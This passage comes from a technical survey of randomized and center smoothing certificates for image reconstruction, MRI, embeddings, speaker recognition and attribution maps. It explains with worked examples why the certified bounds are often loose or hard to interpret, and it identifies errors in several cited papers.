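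A certificate could not explain this success. CertSR uses noise levels between 0.03 and 0.07 against these attacks, while the attacks that Chaouai and Tamaazousti illustrate can change every pixel value by 10 brightness steps out of 255. For a 120 by 120 pixel color input, that is an ℓ2 norm of about 8.2. With σ = 0.06, ε/σ is about 136, so the guaranteed interval covers the entire range of possible values.

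The number of samples is a second obstacle. CertSR draws 21 noisy copies of each image, which Chaouai and Tamaazousti consider enough because pixel values vary little between outputs. That may be enough to produce a good picture, but a guarantee requires reliable estimates of the outer quantiles. With 21 samples and 99% confidence, the smallest and largest values can bound the median of a single pixel value only up to ε = 0.76σ. An output of 480 by 480 pixels has 691,200 color values. If one divides the permitted failure probability equally among them, 21 samples are too few to certify all the intervals together, even for ε = 0. For ε = σ, about 109 samples would be enough to bound the exact medians.

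Much of the improvement comes from the training. On one set of artificially degraded images, training on noise reduced LPIPS from 0.56 to 0.22, and adding the median reduced it only to 0.21. On another set, the combination mattered more, giving 0.33 compared with 0.47 for training alone and 0.48 for the median alone. Chaouai and Tamaazousti also chose a noise level between 0.03 and 0.07 to suit the attack, by comparing results on the same images. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not do this.

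### The gap between theory and practice in MRI

Randomized smoothing for MRI has produced both better images and a theorem. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to a type of network that reconstructs a scan in several rounds. In each round, a neural network removes noise from the current image, and a second step adjusts the result to fit the scanner's measurements. SMUG runs the denoising network on several noisy copies of the image in every round and averages the results before the adjustment.

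They prove that a perturbation δ of the measurements can change the reconstruction by at most C‖δ‖, provided only that the denoising network's output has bounded norm. The constant C depends on the number of rounds and the noise level. With enough noise and suitably scaled measurements, C falls to about 1, so the reconstruction can change only slightly more than the measurements did.

C stays bounded as the number of rounds increases only if the noise is extreme. For a scan with one receiver coil, σ must be greater than about 0.8 times the largest norm of a whole denoised picture. In a 320 by 320 pixel picture, the noise in each pixel would have to be about 255 times the typical brightness. If the noise is 1% of the brightness, each round multiplies C by about 25,000, so C exceeds 10³⁵ after the eight rounds that Liang and colleagues use. They present the theorem as a baseline for this type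 of network, but it gives no useful limit at practical noise levels.

SMUG's measured performance is much better than this bound. Liang and colleagues attacked each method with a ten-step search. At a moderate attack strength, a version of SMUG that learns how much weight to give each noisy copy beat both adversarial training and a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps, by more than 1 decibel. These results cover only the attacks they tried, and a stronger search might do more damage.

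Liang and colleagues also found that smoothing the entire reconstruction network, instead of its denoising part, was ineffective. Center smoothing also treats the whole model as one function, so it may have the same problem. But the whole-network version they tested averaged only ten noisy outputs, so the result doesn't show how center smoothing would perform. The averaging bound doesn't apply to the whole network, because the step that fits the picture to the measurements can produce arbitrarily large outputs. Center smoothing has a theoretical advantage here because it needs no limit on the outputs.

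Noise would remain a severe problem. Suppose one wanted to certify a scan with 100,000 measured values against the perturbations of Buğday and colleagues, at h = 2. The attacker can change every value a little, so the noise in each value must be about √100,000/2, or 158, times as large as the attacker's typical change, which is an increase of 44 decibels. In the single-coil knee scans, the attack left the simple picture at 55.6 decibels, so the smoothing noise would reduce it to about 12. The noise would then typically be a quarter of the picture's maximum brightness, and the network would have to produce an image of the knee accurate enough for a doctor to use from data this noisy.

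Computing time is a further barrier for the slowest models. The diffusion model in Liang and colleagues' comparison takes nearly five minutes per scan. At that speed, the 20,000 runs that SMOOTH normally needs for one output would take about 69 days on a single graphics card, and certifying that output with another million runs would take almost ten years. A diffusion model's own randomness would not invalidate the guarantee, as long as it is independent of the input noise, because the Gaussian bound also holds for functions with random outputs.

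## Results on embeddings and feature attributions

Similar items have nearby embeddings, so most systems that use embeddings measure the distances between them. An image search returns the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A voice login compares a new recording with a stored one from the account holder. In few-shot learning, a model must recognize categories it was not trained on, using one or a few labeled examples of each. A common method averages the examples' embeddings into one prototype per category, then assigns each new image to the nearest prototype.

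The user of such a system cares about the decision, so a certified output radius for the embedding helps only if it is small enough to leave the decision unchanged.

### From a bounded distance to an unchanged decision

Let z be the smoothed embedding of a clean input, d₁ its distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ its distance to the second-nearest. The nearest prototype cannot change if

ε2 < (d₂ − d₁)/2.

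To prove this, suppose an attack moves the embedding from z to z′, a distance of at most ε2. By the triangle inequality, z′ is at most d₁ + ε2 from the original nearest prototype. Every other prototype is at least d₂ from z, so it is at least d₂ − ε2 from z′. The original prototype is still the nearest if d₁ + ε2 < d₂ − ε2, which is the condition above.

For example, a bird's embedding might lie 0.30 from the crow prototype and 0.50 from the raven prototype. With ε2 = 0.08, the attacked embedding is at most 0.38 from the crow prototype and at least 0.42 from the raven prototype, so the crow prototype is still nearest. With ε2 = 0.12, these limits become 0.42 and 0.38, so the certificate no longer guarantees this. Since the sample-point center gives ε2 = 3R̂, the guarantee requires R̂ to be below one sixth of the gap between the two original distances, or about 0.033 here. The rule needs the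 full triangle inequality, so it works with angular distance but not directly with cosine distance.

Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) prove the same rule for image search in *RetrievalGuard*. They compare the nearest stored picture of the correct category with the nearest picture of any other category. An attack may then change which picture comes first, but not its category.

A voice login compares a recording with one stored speaker and accepts it if the distance is below a threshold. The decision is safe if ε2 is smaller than the difference between the distance and the threshold. In an image search, an attacker may be able to alter the stored pictures as well as the query. If each embedding can move by ε2, every distance can change by up to 2ε2, so ε2 must be below a quarter of the gap.

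For longer lists of results, counting the pictures that might overtake a given picture shows how far it could fall. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2025) certifies that a picture's rank changes by at most a chosen number of places, by comparing upper and lower bounds on each distance. The same comparison works with ε2. If four pictures lie 0.20, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.45 from the query and ε2 is 0.05, only the second and third can overtake the first, so it stays in the top three.

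### Averaging embeddings for few-shot learning

Kumar and Goldstein's experiments include no embeddings, and later researchers have mostly averaged embeddings instead of looking for their center. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, do this for models that scale every embedding to length 1. Their smoothed embedding g(x) is the mean of f(x + δ) over Gaussian noise δ. They prove that

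‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖, with L = √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

The proof bounds the rate at which g changes as x moves in any direction v. This rate is the mean of the product of f(x + δ) and the component of δ along v, divided by σ². Because f has length 1, the rate is at most the mean absolute size of that component, divided by σ². The component is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of pixels, so its mean absolute size is σ√(2/π). The bound is therefore √(2/π)/σ, which depends on neither the input dimension nor the embedding dimension.

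The next step is to find how far g(x) must move to change the decision. In Euclidean space, the points equally far from two prototypes c₁ and c₂ form a flat boundary. The distance from g(x) to this boundary is

γ = (d₂² − d₁²)/(2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

This equals half the gap multiplied by (d₁ + d₂)/‖c₁ − c₂‖. By the triangle inequality, that factor is at least 1, so γ is at least half the gap. Dividing γ by L gives a certified radius of about 1.25σγ.

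Pautov and colleagues print the formula for γ with ‖c₁ − c₂‖² in the denominator, although their own derivation gives ‖c₁ − c₂‖. The square makes the radius too large whenever the prototypes are less than 1 apart. At a distance of 0.5, it doubles the radius. Their algorithm also uses the squared distance.

They also consider only the two nearest prototypes, and the second-nearest prototype does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose that three prototypes lie on a circle at 0°, −20° and 50°, and the embedding lies at 10°. The prototype at 0° is nearest and the one at −20° is second-nearest. The boundary between these two is at −10°, which is 20° from the embedding, but the boundary between the prototypes at 0° and 50° is at 25°, only 15° away. A correct certificate must use the smallest of the radii for all rival prototypes. The half-gap rule avoids this problem because the second-nearest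 prototype always has the smallest gap.

Pautov and colleagues tested their method on 500 images from each of three datasets: bird photographs (CUB-200-2011), a subset of ImageNet (*mini*ImageNet) and small photographs (CIFAR-FS). The test categories did not appear in training. The network produced 512 numbers per image, and the usual noise level was σ = 1.0. In the one-example case, every prototype has length 1, so γ cannot exceed 1 and no correct radius can exceed 1.25.

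The procedure draws samples until it identifies the nearest prototypes, up to a limit of 500,000. It failed for 1.6% to 2.4% of images when each category had one labeled example, and for 1.2% to 3.8% when each had five. Most images needed fewer than 10,000 samples. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, certifying an image from the bird dataset took about 0.04 seconds with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

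Pautov and colleagues also attacked the smoothed models. A 20-step search lowered accuracy more than a one-step attack did, especially for larger perturbations, but accuracy remained well above the certified level. The certified level is uncertain because of the error in the denominator.

### Averages, centers and the scatter of embeddings

Wu and colleagues also average embeddings. If no embedding is longer than F, they prove that an input change of size ε moves the average by at most

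2F · erf(ε/(2√2σ)).

This is the averaging bound from the image experiments with √d replaced by 2F, the largest possible distance between two embeddings. It is tight because a model that returns F for positive numbers and −F for negative ones attains it. Combined with the half-gap rule, it gives a certified radius of 2σΦ⁻¹(½ + (d₂ − d₁)/(8F)), where d₁ is the distance to the nearest picture of the correct category and d₂ is the distance to the nearest picture of any other category.

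The number of samples needed barely depends on the length of the embedding. Wu and colleagues' formula gives about 12,600 samples for estimating an average embedding of 128 numbers to within 0.05F with 99.9% confidence, and about 15,000 for an embedding ten times as long.

Averaging requires outputs that can be added together and whose length has a known limit. Embeddings scaled to length 1 meet both conditions, so the conditions are not very limiting here. Center smoothing needs neither, but it must cover the spread of individual outputs, which averaging can cancel out.

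Suppose that two prototypes of length 1 are 60° apart, and that the average noisy embedding points exactly at the nearer one, c₁, with length 0.8. Pautov and colleagues' method, with the denominator corrected, certifies a radius of 0.50σ. Wu and colleagues' certifies 0.45σ. Many distributions of noisy embeddings have this average, and center smoothing gives very different results for them:

- If 90% of the noisy embeddings equal c₁ and 10% point the opposite way, the center is c₁ and R̂ is zero until the required share reaches 90%. With the usual settings, center smoothing certifies the decision up to about 1.15σ, more than twice the radius from averaging.
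- If every noisy embedding has a component of 0.8 along c₁ and a component of 0.6 in a random perpendicular direction, almost any two are about 0.85 apart in 512 dimensions. The certificate is then 3 × 0.85, or about 2.5. This is useless because embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart.

Center smoothing suits models that usually return nearly the same embedding under noise but occasionally return a very different one, while averaging suits models whose embeddings all shift a little in unrelated directions. The second pattern seems more likely for a network that receives heavy noise in every pixel, which may be why averaging became the usual choice.

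### Voices, faces and captions

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, average voice embeddings to identify who is speaking. They then reduce the average to a score between 0 and 1:

φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩/(2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

The angle brackets denote the inner product, and c₁ and c₂ are the prototypes of the two nearest speakers, scaled to length 1. The score is one half when the two speakers are equally close. Since the score is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, the theory for classifiers gives a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(φ).

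In the 60° example, φ is 0.7 and the radius is 0.52σ, slightly above the corrected 0.50σ from Pautov and colleagues. For embeddings closer to the boundary, the two formulas are almost identical, so Korzh and colleagues found only a marginal improvement in their experiments. Part of that improvement may come from the mistaken square, which they carried over when calculating the older method's radius. Their own formula considers only the two nearest speakers, so it can overstate the radius when a third speaker has a closer boundary.

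Korzh and colleagues tested two models on three-second clips from the VoxCeleb collection of speech recordings, with 1,118 enrolled speakers. Without smoothing, the models identified 88.3% and 95.0% of clips correctly. At the default noise level of 0.01, the certificates covered only perturbations with a norm of a few thousandths. This is little more than the rounding in an ordinary audio file, since rounding a three-second recording to 16 bits changes it by about 0.002 if its values run from −1 to 1. Accuracy under actual attacks was much higher than certified accuracy, though they warn that stronger attacks might reduce it.

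The radius also depends on where the noise is added. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) show in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that a waveform radius of 0.008 was 84 decibels below the signal for one-second spoken words and 91 decibels below it for five-second environmental sounds. If the noise is added after the waveform is converted into a spectrum, the certificate covers changes to the spectrum, and no simple conversion gives a waveform radius. The same applies to ε1 in center smoothing.

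Korzh and colleagues note that their method cannot certify a voice login, because the score needs a second speaker. A bound on how far the embedding can move avoids this limitation, since one can compare the bound with the acceptance threshold.

Other certificates for embedding models use the majority vote of a smoothed classifier. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) applies the vote to the identities that face recognition models return. The models resisted the attacks tested, but their certified accuracy was "remarkably low" for changes that preserve a person's identity. The paper concludes that stronger attacks can fool these models, but the lack of a certificate alone does not show that such attacks exist.

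CLIP, a model from OpenAI, embeds images and captions in the same space and labels an image with the caption that matches it best. In *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) certify the label by majority vote over noisy copies of the image. New captions do not change the embeddings of these copies, so the method stores and reuses them. This made certification for a new set of captions 46 times faster on ImageNet. Replacing the stored embeddings with random draws from a fitted normal distribution made it 137 times faster but removed the guarantee.

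Center smoothing could use the same property more directly. A certificate for the image embedding does not depend on the captions, so one value of ε2 would work for any list of labels, and the half-gap rule would determine which labels are safe.

CLIP performs poorly on images with the noise that smoothing adds. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that plain smoothing raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 4.0% to 24.7% at a radius of 0.5, but left it vulnerable at 1.0. Removing the noise with a diffusion model before CLIP processes the image worked better.

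| Work | Task | What it combines across noisy copies | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pautov and colleagues | few-shot learning | average embedding | nearest prototype |
| Wu and colleagues | image search | average embedding | category of the first result |
| Kakizaki and colleagues | image search | average distance | limited change in rank |
| Korzh and colleagues | speaker identification | average embedding, reduced to a score | nearest speaker |
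| *Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* | face recognition | majority vote | identity |
| Nirala and colleagues | image labeling with captions | majority vote | label |

### Center smoothing on attribution maps

An attribution map scores how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind, a saliency map, records how sharply the classifier's output changes with each pixel. An attacker can alter an image so that the label stays the same but the map changes. This could mislead a doctor who uses the map to check whether the classifier relied on the tumor or on something irrelevant.

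Wang and Kong, in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, applied center smoothing to saliency maps for MNIST digits from a network trained to keep its attributions stable. They set h = 1 and used cosine distance, for which the certificate is 10R̂ instead of 3R̂. The last column below estimates the certificate they would have obtained by converting R̂ to an angle and tripling it, assuming they used the factor of 10.

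| ε1 | Reported bound on 1 − cosine | Estimated bound using the angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.207 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.729 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 1.843 | 1.28 |
| 0.4 | 1.907 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 1.35 |

Wang and Kong consider only cosine similarities between 0 and 1, so in their setting a bound of 1 or more on the cosine distance excludes nothing. Saliency maps can have negative entries, which allow cosine distances of up to 2. Even on that scale, the bound at ε1 = 0.1 excludes only angles above 102°, and the bound at ε1 = 0.5 excludes only angles above 176°. Using the angle instead of the cosine distance would bring the bound for the smallest perturbation just below 1, but the certificate would still allow an almost perpendicular map.

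The estimated values of R̂ correspond to angles of 28° to 37°. Maps of noisy digits therefore differed considerably even without an attacker, and changing the distance formula does not remove this variation.

### Averaging attributions over a ball

Wang and Kong's alternative draws the noise uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius r and averages the attribution maps. The average for x comes from a ball around x, and the average for x′ from a ball around x′. Points in the overlap contribute equally to both averages, so only the points outside it can make the averages differ. If no attribution map is longer than M, the difference is at most

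a = M · V_U/V_S,

where V_S is the volume of one ball and V_U is the total volume that lies in exactly one of the two. Writing ḡ for the average map at x, they conclude that the cosine similarity is at least

T = ‖ḡ‖/√(‖ḡ‖² + a²).

They evaluated this bound on integrated gradients, which add up the classifier's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the actual one. On MNIST, with perturbations of size 0.5, the bound for an ordinary network rose from 0.30 to 0.51 as r increased from 0.5 to 3.5. The best network reached 0.64. On ImageNet, the bounds for the same perturbation size were between 0.26 and 0.30, and each image took about 15 seconds. These figures are not directly comparable with the center smoothing results, because those are for saliency maps and, at the larger radii, involve much heavier noise.

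There is also an error in the proof. It assumes that the worst change to ḡ is perpendicular to it, but a change that tilts slightly backward turns the map further. If a is less than ‖ḡ‖, the correct minimum is

√(1 − a²/‖ḡ‖²).

For a = 0.5‖ḡ‖, this is 0.866 instead of 0.894. If a is greater than ‖ḡ‖, which happens whenever T is below about 0.707, a change of length a can reverse the map completely, so the argument gives no guarantee. All the bounds reported above are below that value, so under the corrected argument they guarantee nothing, like the ones from center smoothing.

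Increasing the ball radius r allows only slightly larger perturbations. An average of maps can't be longer than M, so a is less than ‖ḡ‖ only if the two balls share more than half their volume. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, this limits the perturbation to about 0.048r, or 0.17 for r = 3.5.

Wang and Kong nevertheless report that at r = 3.5 the similarity stays above 0.9 for perturbations of up to 0.40. Even their uncorrected formula gives at most 0.49 there, so their calculation must differ from the formula, perhaps because they used too small a value for M.

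Wang and Kong's attacks did not expose these problems. They attacked each MNIST digit 20 times, or 200,000 images per setting, and never found a similarity below their bound. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they measured how similar the ranking of pixels was before and after an attack, with 1 meaning an unchanged order. Averaging raised this score from 0.17 to 0.38 for integrated gradients on an ordinary network, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 on a network already trained for stable attributions.

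## Why the bounds are often loose or hard to interpret

A certified output radius ε2 may be large because the smoothed output can really move that far, or because the proof overestimates the movement. CERTIFY returns a single number that doesn't separate the two. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong judged the bounds for attribution maps too loose to be meaningful. But the maps also varied a great deal under noise, so the proof was only partly responsible for the large bounds.

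Even an accurate bound can be hard to interpret. For example, few people could tell whether a total variation distance of 300 between two photographs is large.

### How each step of the proof enlarges the bound

The overestimate is easiest to measure on a model that can be solved exactly, such as f(x) = w·x, a weighted sum of the input values in which the squares of the weights add up to 1. A perturbation of size ε1 changes this sum by at most ε1. The noisy outputs follow a normal distribution around w·x with standard deviation σ, so the smoothed output, which is the center of the shortest interval that holds half of them, is w·x. The smoothed output therefore also moves by at most ε1, and the tightest possible certificate is ε1.

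Theorem 1 needs a ball that holds slightly more than a share Φ(h) of the outputs. For a normal distribution, its radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹((1 + Φ(h))/2),

which is 1.41σ at h = 1 and 2.28σ at h = 2. Since ε1 = hσ, the bound 2R is 2.82 times the true movement at h = 1 and 2.28 times at h = 2. The table builds up the full certificate one step at a time, with every bound divided by ε1.

| Step | h = 1 | h = 2 |
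|---|---|---|
| True largest movement | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Triangle inequality, both radii known exactly | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| Larger radius used for both balls | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Gaussian bound used instead of knowledge of f (2R) | 2.82 | 2.28 |
| Allowance for a sample-point center (3R) | 4.23 | 3.42 |
| Slack Δ = 0.05 | 4.54 | 3.59 |
| Sampling margin, m = 1,000,000 | 4.56 | 3.64 |
| Sampling margin, m = 10,000 instead | 4.74 | 5.23 |

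The triangle inequality overestimates how far the center moves, even when every radius is exact, because it allows for the case where the balls around the old and new centers barely touch, on opposite sides of a shared point. In this model, the two balls overlap heavily.

The next increase comes from also using the larger radius for the ball around the new center, even though the smallest interval that holds half of the outputs there has a radius of only 0.67σ.

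At h = 1, the allowance for using a sample point as the center adds more to the bound than any other step, and it is almost entirely unnecessary for this model, as it is for the pupil locator. The bound is even looser for distances that satisfy only a relaxed triangle inequality, reaching up to 10R̂ for cosine distance and LPIPS.

Sampling error hardly matters with a million samples. With 10,000 samples at h = 2, it adds 1.64 to the ratio, more than the allowance for using a sample point as the center and the excess from the triangle inequality combined. Drawing more samples removes only this part of the looseness.

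### The worst function that fits the samples

CERTIFY measures only what share of the outputs lies inside a ball, and the Gaussian bound then assumes the least favorable model with that share. In the linear example, half of the outputs outside the ball lie above it and half lie below. An attacker who pushes the sum upward moves some outputs out through the top of the ball but brings others in from below. In the least favorable model, all the outside outputs are on the side the attacker pushes toward, so none come back in. The certificate therefore needs a radius of 1.41σ at h = 1, although 1.05σ would be enough for the actual model.

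*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo et al., 2022) studies this gap for classifiers. It defines the perfect certificate as the lowest probability that an attacker can force on the actual classifier. An ordinary certificate is the lowest probability that the attacker can force on any classifier that responds to the noise in the same way. The difference between the two is the underestimation.

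In one extreme case, the noise is spread uniformly over a Euclidean ball of radius r, and the classifier returns the same label everywhere except inside a cone so thin that it has no volume. No perturbation can lower that label's probability from 100%. Yet if an attacker can move the input by r/10, the ordinary certificate guarantees a probability of 92.5% in three dimensions and only about 0.6% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so even a small shift moves most of the noise outside the original ball, where the certificate must allow for the classifier returning a different label everywhere.

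These percentages don't apply to center smoothing because its Gaussian noise has no such edge. Their underlying cause still applies, since center smoothing also relies on a single probability measured under a single noise distribution.

Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for the gap in real networks. When they increased the noise radius by 0.05 for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with uniform noise, the probability of the label went up for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This cannot happen at a point where the ordinary certificate is optimal, so a better analysis could have improved the guarantee for those images. They conclude that the looseness comes from how researchers compute certificates, not from smoothing itself. Probing the model with several noise distributions can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to perfect, but the number needed generally grows exponentially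 with the input dimension.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon et al., 2025) attributes part of the gap to smoothness that the certificate ignores. The paper estimates how much a network's output can change per unit of input change near an image. For a ResNet-110, the estimate was 235 after training without noise and 19 after training with noise of σ = 0.5. An easily computed provable bound, the product of the sensitivities of all the layers, was about ten billion for the network trained with noise. The estimates can't be used in a strict certificate because they come from a search that may miss the steepest direction.

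For models that return one number, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* shows how much a little more information can help. It bounds the movement of the average output, using the variance C of the noisy outputs and the slope G of the average:

√(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(e^(h²) − 1 − h²) + ε1‖G‖.

In the linear example, C = σ² and ‖G‖ = 1, so the first term disappears and the bound is exactly ε1. Using the variance alone gives 1.31ε1 at h = 1 and 3.66ε1 at h = 2. These bounds can be compared fairly with 2.82 and 2.28 because the average and the center coincide for this model. The single measured share summarizes a linear model poorly, but at h = 2 it is still better than the variance.

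### Rare outputs and large h

The center comes from the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs, but the certificate requires a ball that holds a larger share. As h grows from 0 to 2, that share rises from 50% to 97.7%. In the linear model, this more than triples R, from 0.67σ to 2.28σ.

The certificate can also increase far more abruptly as h grows. Suppose a model that locates the left pupil is within 1 pixel of the center on 97% of noisy copies, but marks the right pupil, 60 pixels away, on the other 3%. These mistakes don't affect the center. With exact probabilities, the certificate is at most 2 pixels as long as h is below 1.88. Just above that value, the ball must include some of the mistakes, and the certificate jumps to about 120 pixels.

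Some of this caution is justified, because at h = 2 the Gaussian bound allows a perturbation to raise the share of mistakes from 3% to as much as 54.7%. The smoothed output would then move to the wrong eye, 60 pixels away. The samples don't show whether this model has such a perturbation.

Lowering h avoids the jump, but for a fixed ε1 it requires adding more noise, which may make the mistakes more frequent. Improving the model would help more than tuning h.

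### A bound above zero for no perturbation

The bound does not vanish as the perturbation shrinks to zero, because R must still cover half of the noisy outputs. Schuchardt and colleagues note that the certificate depends on R̂, a value between the median and the maximum of the sampled distances from the smoothed output.

In the linear example, the bound 2R is 1.35σ even at ε1 = 0, and 3R is 2.02σ. For small perturbations, most of the bound comes from this floor. At h = 0.1, 2R is almost 15 times the true movement.

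The floor exists because the center can jump. Suppose f returns −1 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones. If the input is just below zero, slightly more than half of the noisy outputs are −1, so the center is −1. An arbitrarily small push across zero makes 1 the majority output, and the center jumps by 2. Theorem 1 gives a bound of 4 here, twice the true movement, but no valid bound for this model could shrink to zero as ε1 does. An average would change smoothly, so bounds for averages have no floor.

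The floor grows with the number of dimensions in which the outputs scatter. For example, the identity function on 3,072 values returns its input unchanged. Its exact center is the clean input, so the smoothed output moves by at most ε1. But the noisy outputs lie about 55.4σ from the center, and 97.7% of them lie within 56.8σ. At h = 2, the bound is therefore 113.7σ, or about 57 times ε1. The bound is already 110.8σ at ε1 = 0, so the attacker's perturbation adds less than 3σ.

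Proving that the model is smooth would not lower this bound. The identity function never magnifies a change, so moving the input by up to ε1 = 2σ moves every noisy output by at most 2σ. A ball of radius 55.4σ + 2σ around the old center would then be guaranteed to contain half of the new outputs, but doubling its radius gives a bound of 114.8σ, which is slightly worse.

With the sample-point center and the usual settings, the bound for the identity function rises to about 118 times ε1. SMOOTH returns one of the noisy outputs, and even the best of 10,000 contains noise with a norm of about 52.7σ. Two runs on the same input therefore return different noisy images, typically 74.5σ apart, which is 37 times ε1 at h = 2. So roughly a third of the certified radius is movement that a user would see even without an attack. Drawing more samples barely helps, because a random image with much less noise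 than the others is extremely rare.

Two color images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 are at most 55.4 apart. With ε1 = 1, the exact bound is 57 and the sampled bound is 118. Both exceed that maximum, even though the exact center moves by at most 1.

A user can lower the floor by reducing σ, but with a million samples CERTIFY fails once h exceeds 2.82. At that limit, the bound for the identity function is still more than 80 times ε1. Using a model that removes noise is more effective. If a network's outputs vary in only a few directions, or hardly at all, the floor falls accordingly. This helps explain why Kumar and Goldstein obtained better certificates from models trained on noisy inputs.

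### Small distances that hide serious changes

Even a perfectly tight bound limits only what the chosen distance measures, and a serious change in the output may be small by that measure.

Kumar and Goldstein give the maximum total variation distance to put their results in perspective. Even the corrected maximum, 11,532 for CIFAR-10, is a poor reference point, because only opposite checkerboards reach it and photographs are much smoother. If neighboring values in a photograph differ by 0.05 on average, its total variation is about 288. By the triangle inequality, two such photographs can be at most 577 apart, whatever they show. A certificate of 600 would be about 5% of the maximum, but it would not rule out an attack that replaces a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck.

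Distances that add up differences over a whole image also don't show where the change is. For example, a brain scan of 320 by 320 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, might contain a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels that is 0.2 brighter than its surroundings. Erasing the lesion changes the scan by a Euclidean distance of 2.0. Darkening every pixel by 0.006, which nobody would notice, changes it by about the same distance. A certificate of 3.0, which is less than 1% of the largest possible distance, allows either change.

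To rule out the erased lesion, ε2 would have to be below 2.0 and R̂ below 0.67. In a typical pixel, the reconstructions from noisy measurements would then have to match the smoothed one to within about half a brightness step out of 255. Total variation distance is no better, because erasing the lesion changes only the 40 pairs of neighboring pixels along its edge, for a distance of 8 out of a possible 408,320.

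Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about attribution maps in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*. They call bounds on whole images "too coarse" because one number cannot show which pixels are stable, and a few unstable pixels can weaken the bound for the whole image. Instead, they label each pixel as important or unimportant, depending on whether its score is among the highest in the map, and certify each label separately. Pixels without a guarantee are left blank, so a doctor could see which parts of the explanation an attacker cannot change.

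Kumar and Goldstein had argued the opposite in favor of center smoothing. When a method certifies each pixel separately, the uncertainties add up, so large images often have many undecided pixels. Center smoothing avoids this by bounding a single distance for the whole output. Both points are correct, and the choice of method depends on whether the user needs to know how much of the output is safe or which part.

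A pseudometric can also assign zero distance to different images. For example, total variation distance ignores a uniform change in brightness. This is easy to fix by adding the difference in average brightness for each color channel. The resulting distance still obeys the triangle inequality and is zero only for identical images. The certificate then limits both kinds of change, but the bound is somewhat larger.

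### Stable outputs and correct outputs

The certificate compares two outputs of the smoothed model. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* defends this choice because the smoothed model is the one people use. Some earlier methods for regression instead measured change from the base model's output, so they give no direct guarantee for the smoothed model's prediction.

The certificate compares the model's outputs with each other, not with the correct answer. For example, a model that always returns the same gray image has R̂ = 0, so its certified bound is zero for every input. If the smoothed output on a clean input is within a distance e of the correct output, then by the triangle inequality the output under attack is within e + ε2 of it. But e is unknown for a new input. A developer can measure its average on test data, but that average is a poor guide to the error for an unusual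 patient.

The user also doesn't know whether the input is clean, but can still certify it because input distance is symmetric. If an attacker changed the input by at most ε1, the output for the clean original is within ε2 of the output the user sees. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate. The user can't tell from the certificate whether an attack took place.

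In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) regard this as a central weakness of certified classifiers. They point out that the certified radius is only the distance to the nearest input with a different label, although researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attacked image that lies far enough inside the wrong region gets its own certificate, and the radius then measures the distance back to the right label.

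If an attacker changes a scan by more than ε1, center smoothing may produce a false reconstruction that is very stable under noise. CERTIFY would then return a small ε2 for the altered scan. The certificate would still be valid, because it covers only inputs near the altered scan.

### Ways to give the number a scale

Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little on its own, because the region within that distance of an input may contain the whole dataset or no other clean examples. The certified output radius has the same problem, but a user can compare it with several other distances.

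The pupil locator from the earlier example had a certificate of 8.7 pixels with σ = 0.5, ε1 = 1 and a million samples. Suppose its average test error is 2 pixels and the strongest known attack moves the smoothed output by 3 pixels. Suppose also that the left pupils in two unrelated photographs are typically 30 pixels apart, and that an iris scanner in the next stage tolerates an error of 12 pixels.

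The certificate looks poor compared with the test error, because an attack might add more than four times the usual error. Schuchardt and colleagues used this comparison for forces on atoms. Its weakness is that a less accurate model makes the same certificate look better.

For images, it is better to compare ε2 with the distance between unrelated outputs than with the theoretical maximum, because those distances actually occur. A few thousand pairs of test outputs are enough to estimate the typical distance. If ε2 is close to it, the certificate does not rule out an attack that swaps one output for an unrelated one. The pupil locator's ε2 is well below the typical distance, but the same would be true of almost any model that can find the face.

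Attacks can show how loose a certified bound might be. If the bound is 8.7 pixels and an attack moves the output by 3, the true limit lies between 3 and 8.7. Kumar and Goldstein's experiments include no attacks, so they don't show how loose the bounds are.

Comparing a bound with the results of a weak attack can easily make the bound look loose when it is nearly tight. Delattre and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under a 40-step attack, and warn that they should ideally have attacked the smoothed classifier directly or used a stronger attack. Their figures therefore probably somewhat overstate both the classifier's robustness and the certificate's looseness. Center smoothing would be even harder to attack, because each step of the search needs many noisy copies of the input, and choosing one output from a sample gives no smooth gradient to follow.

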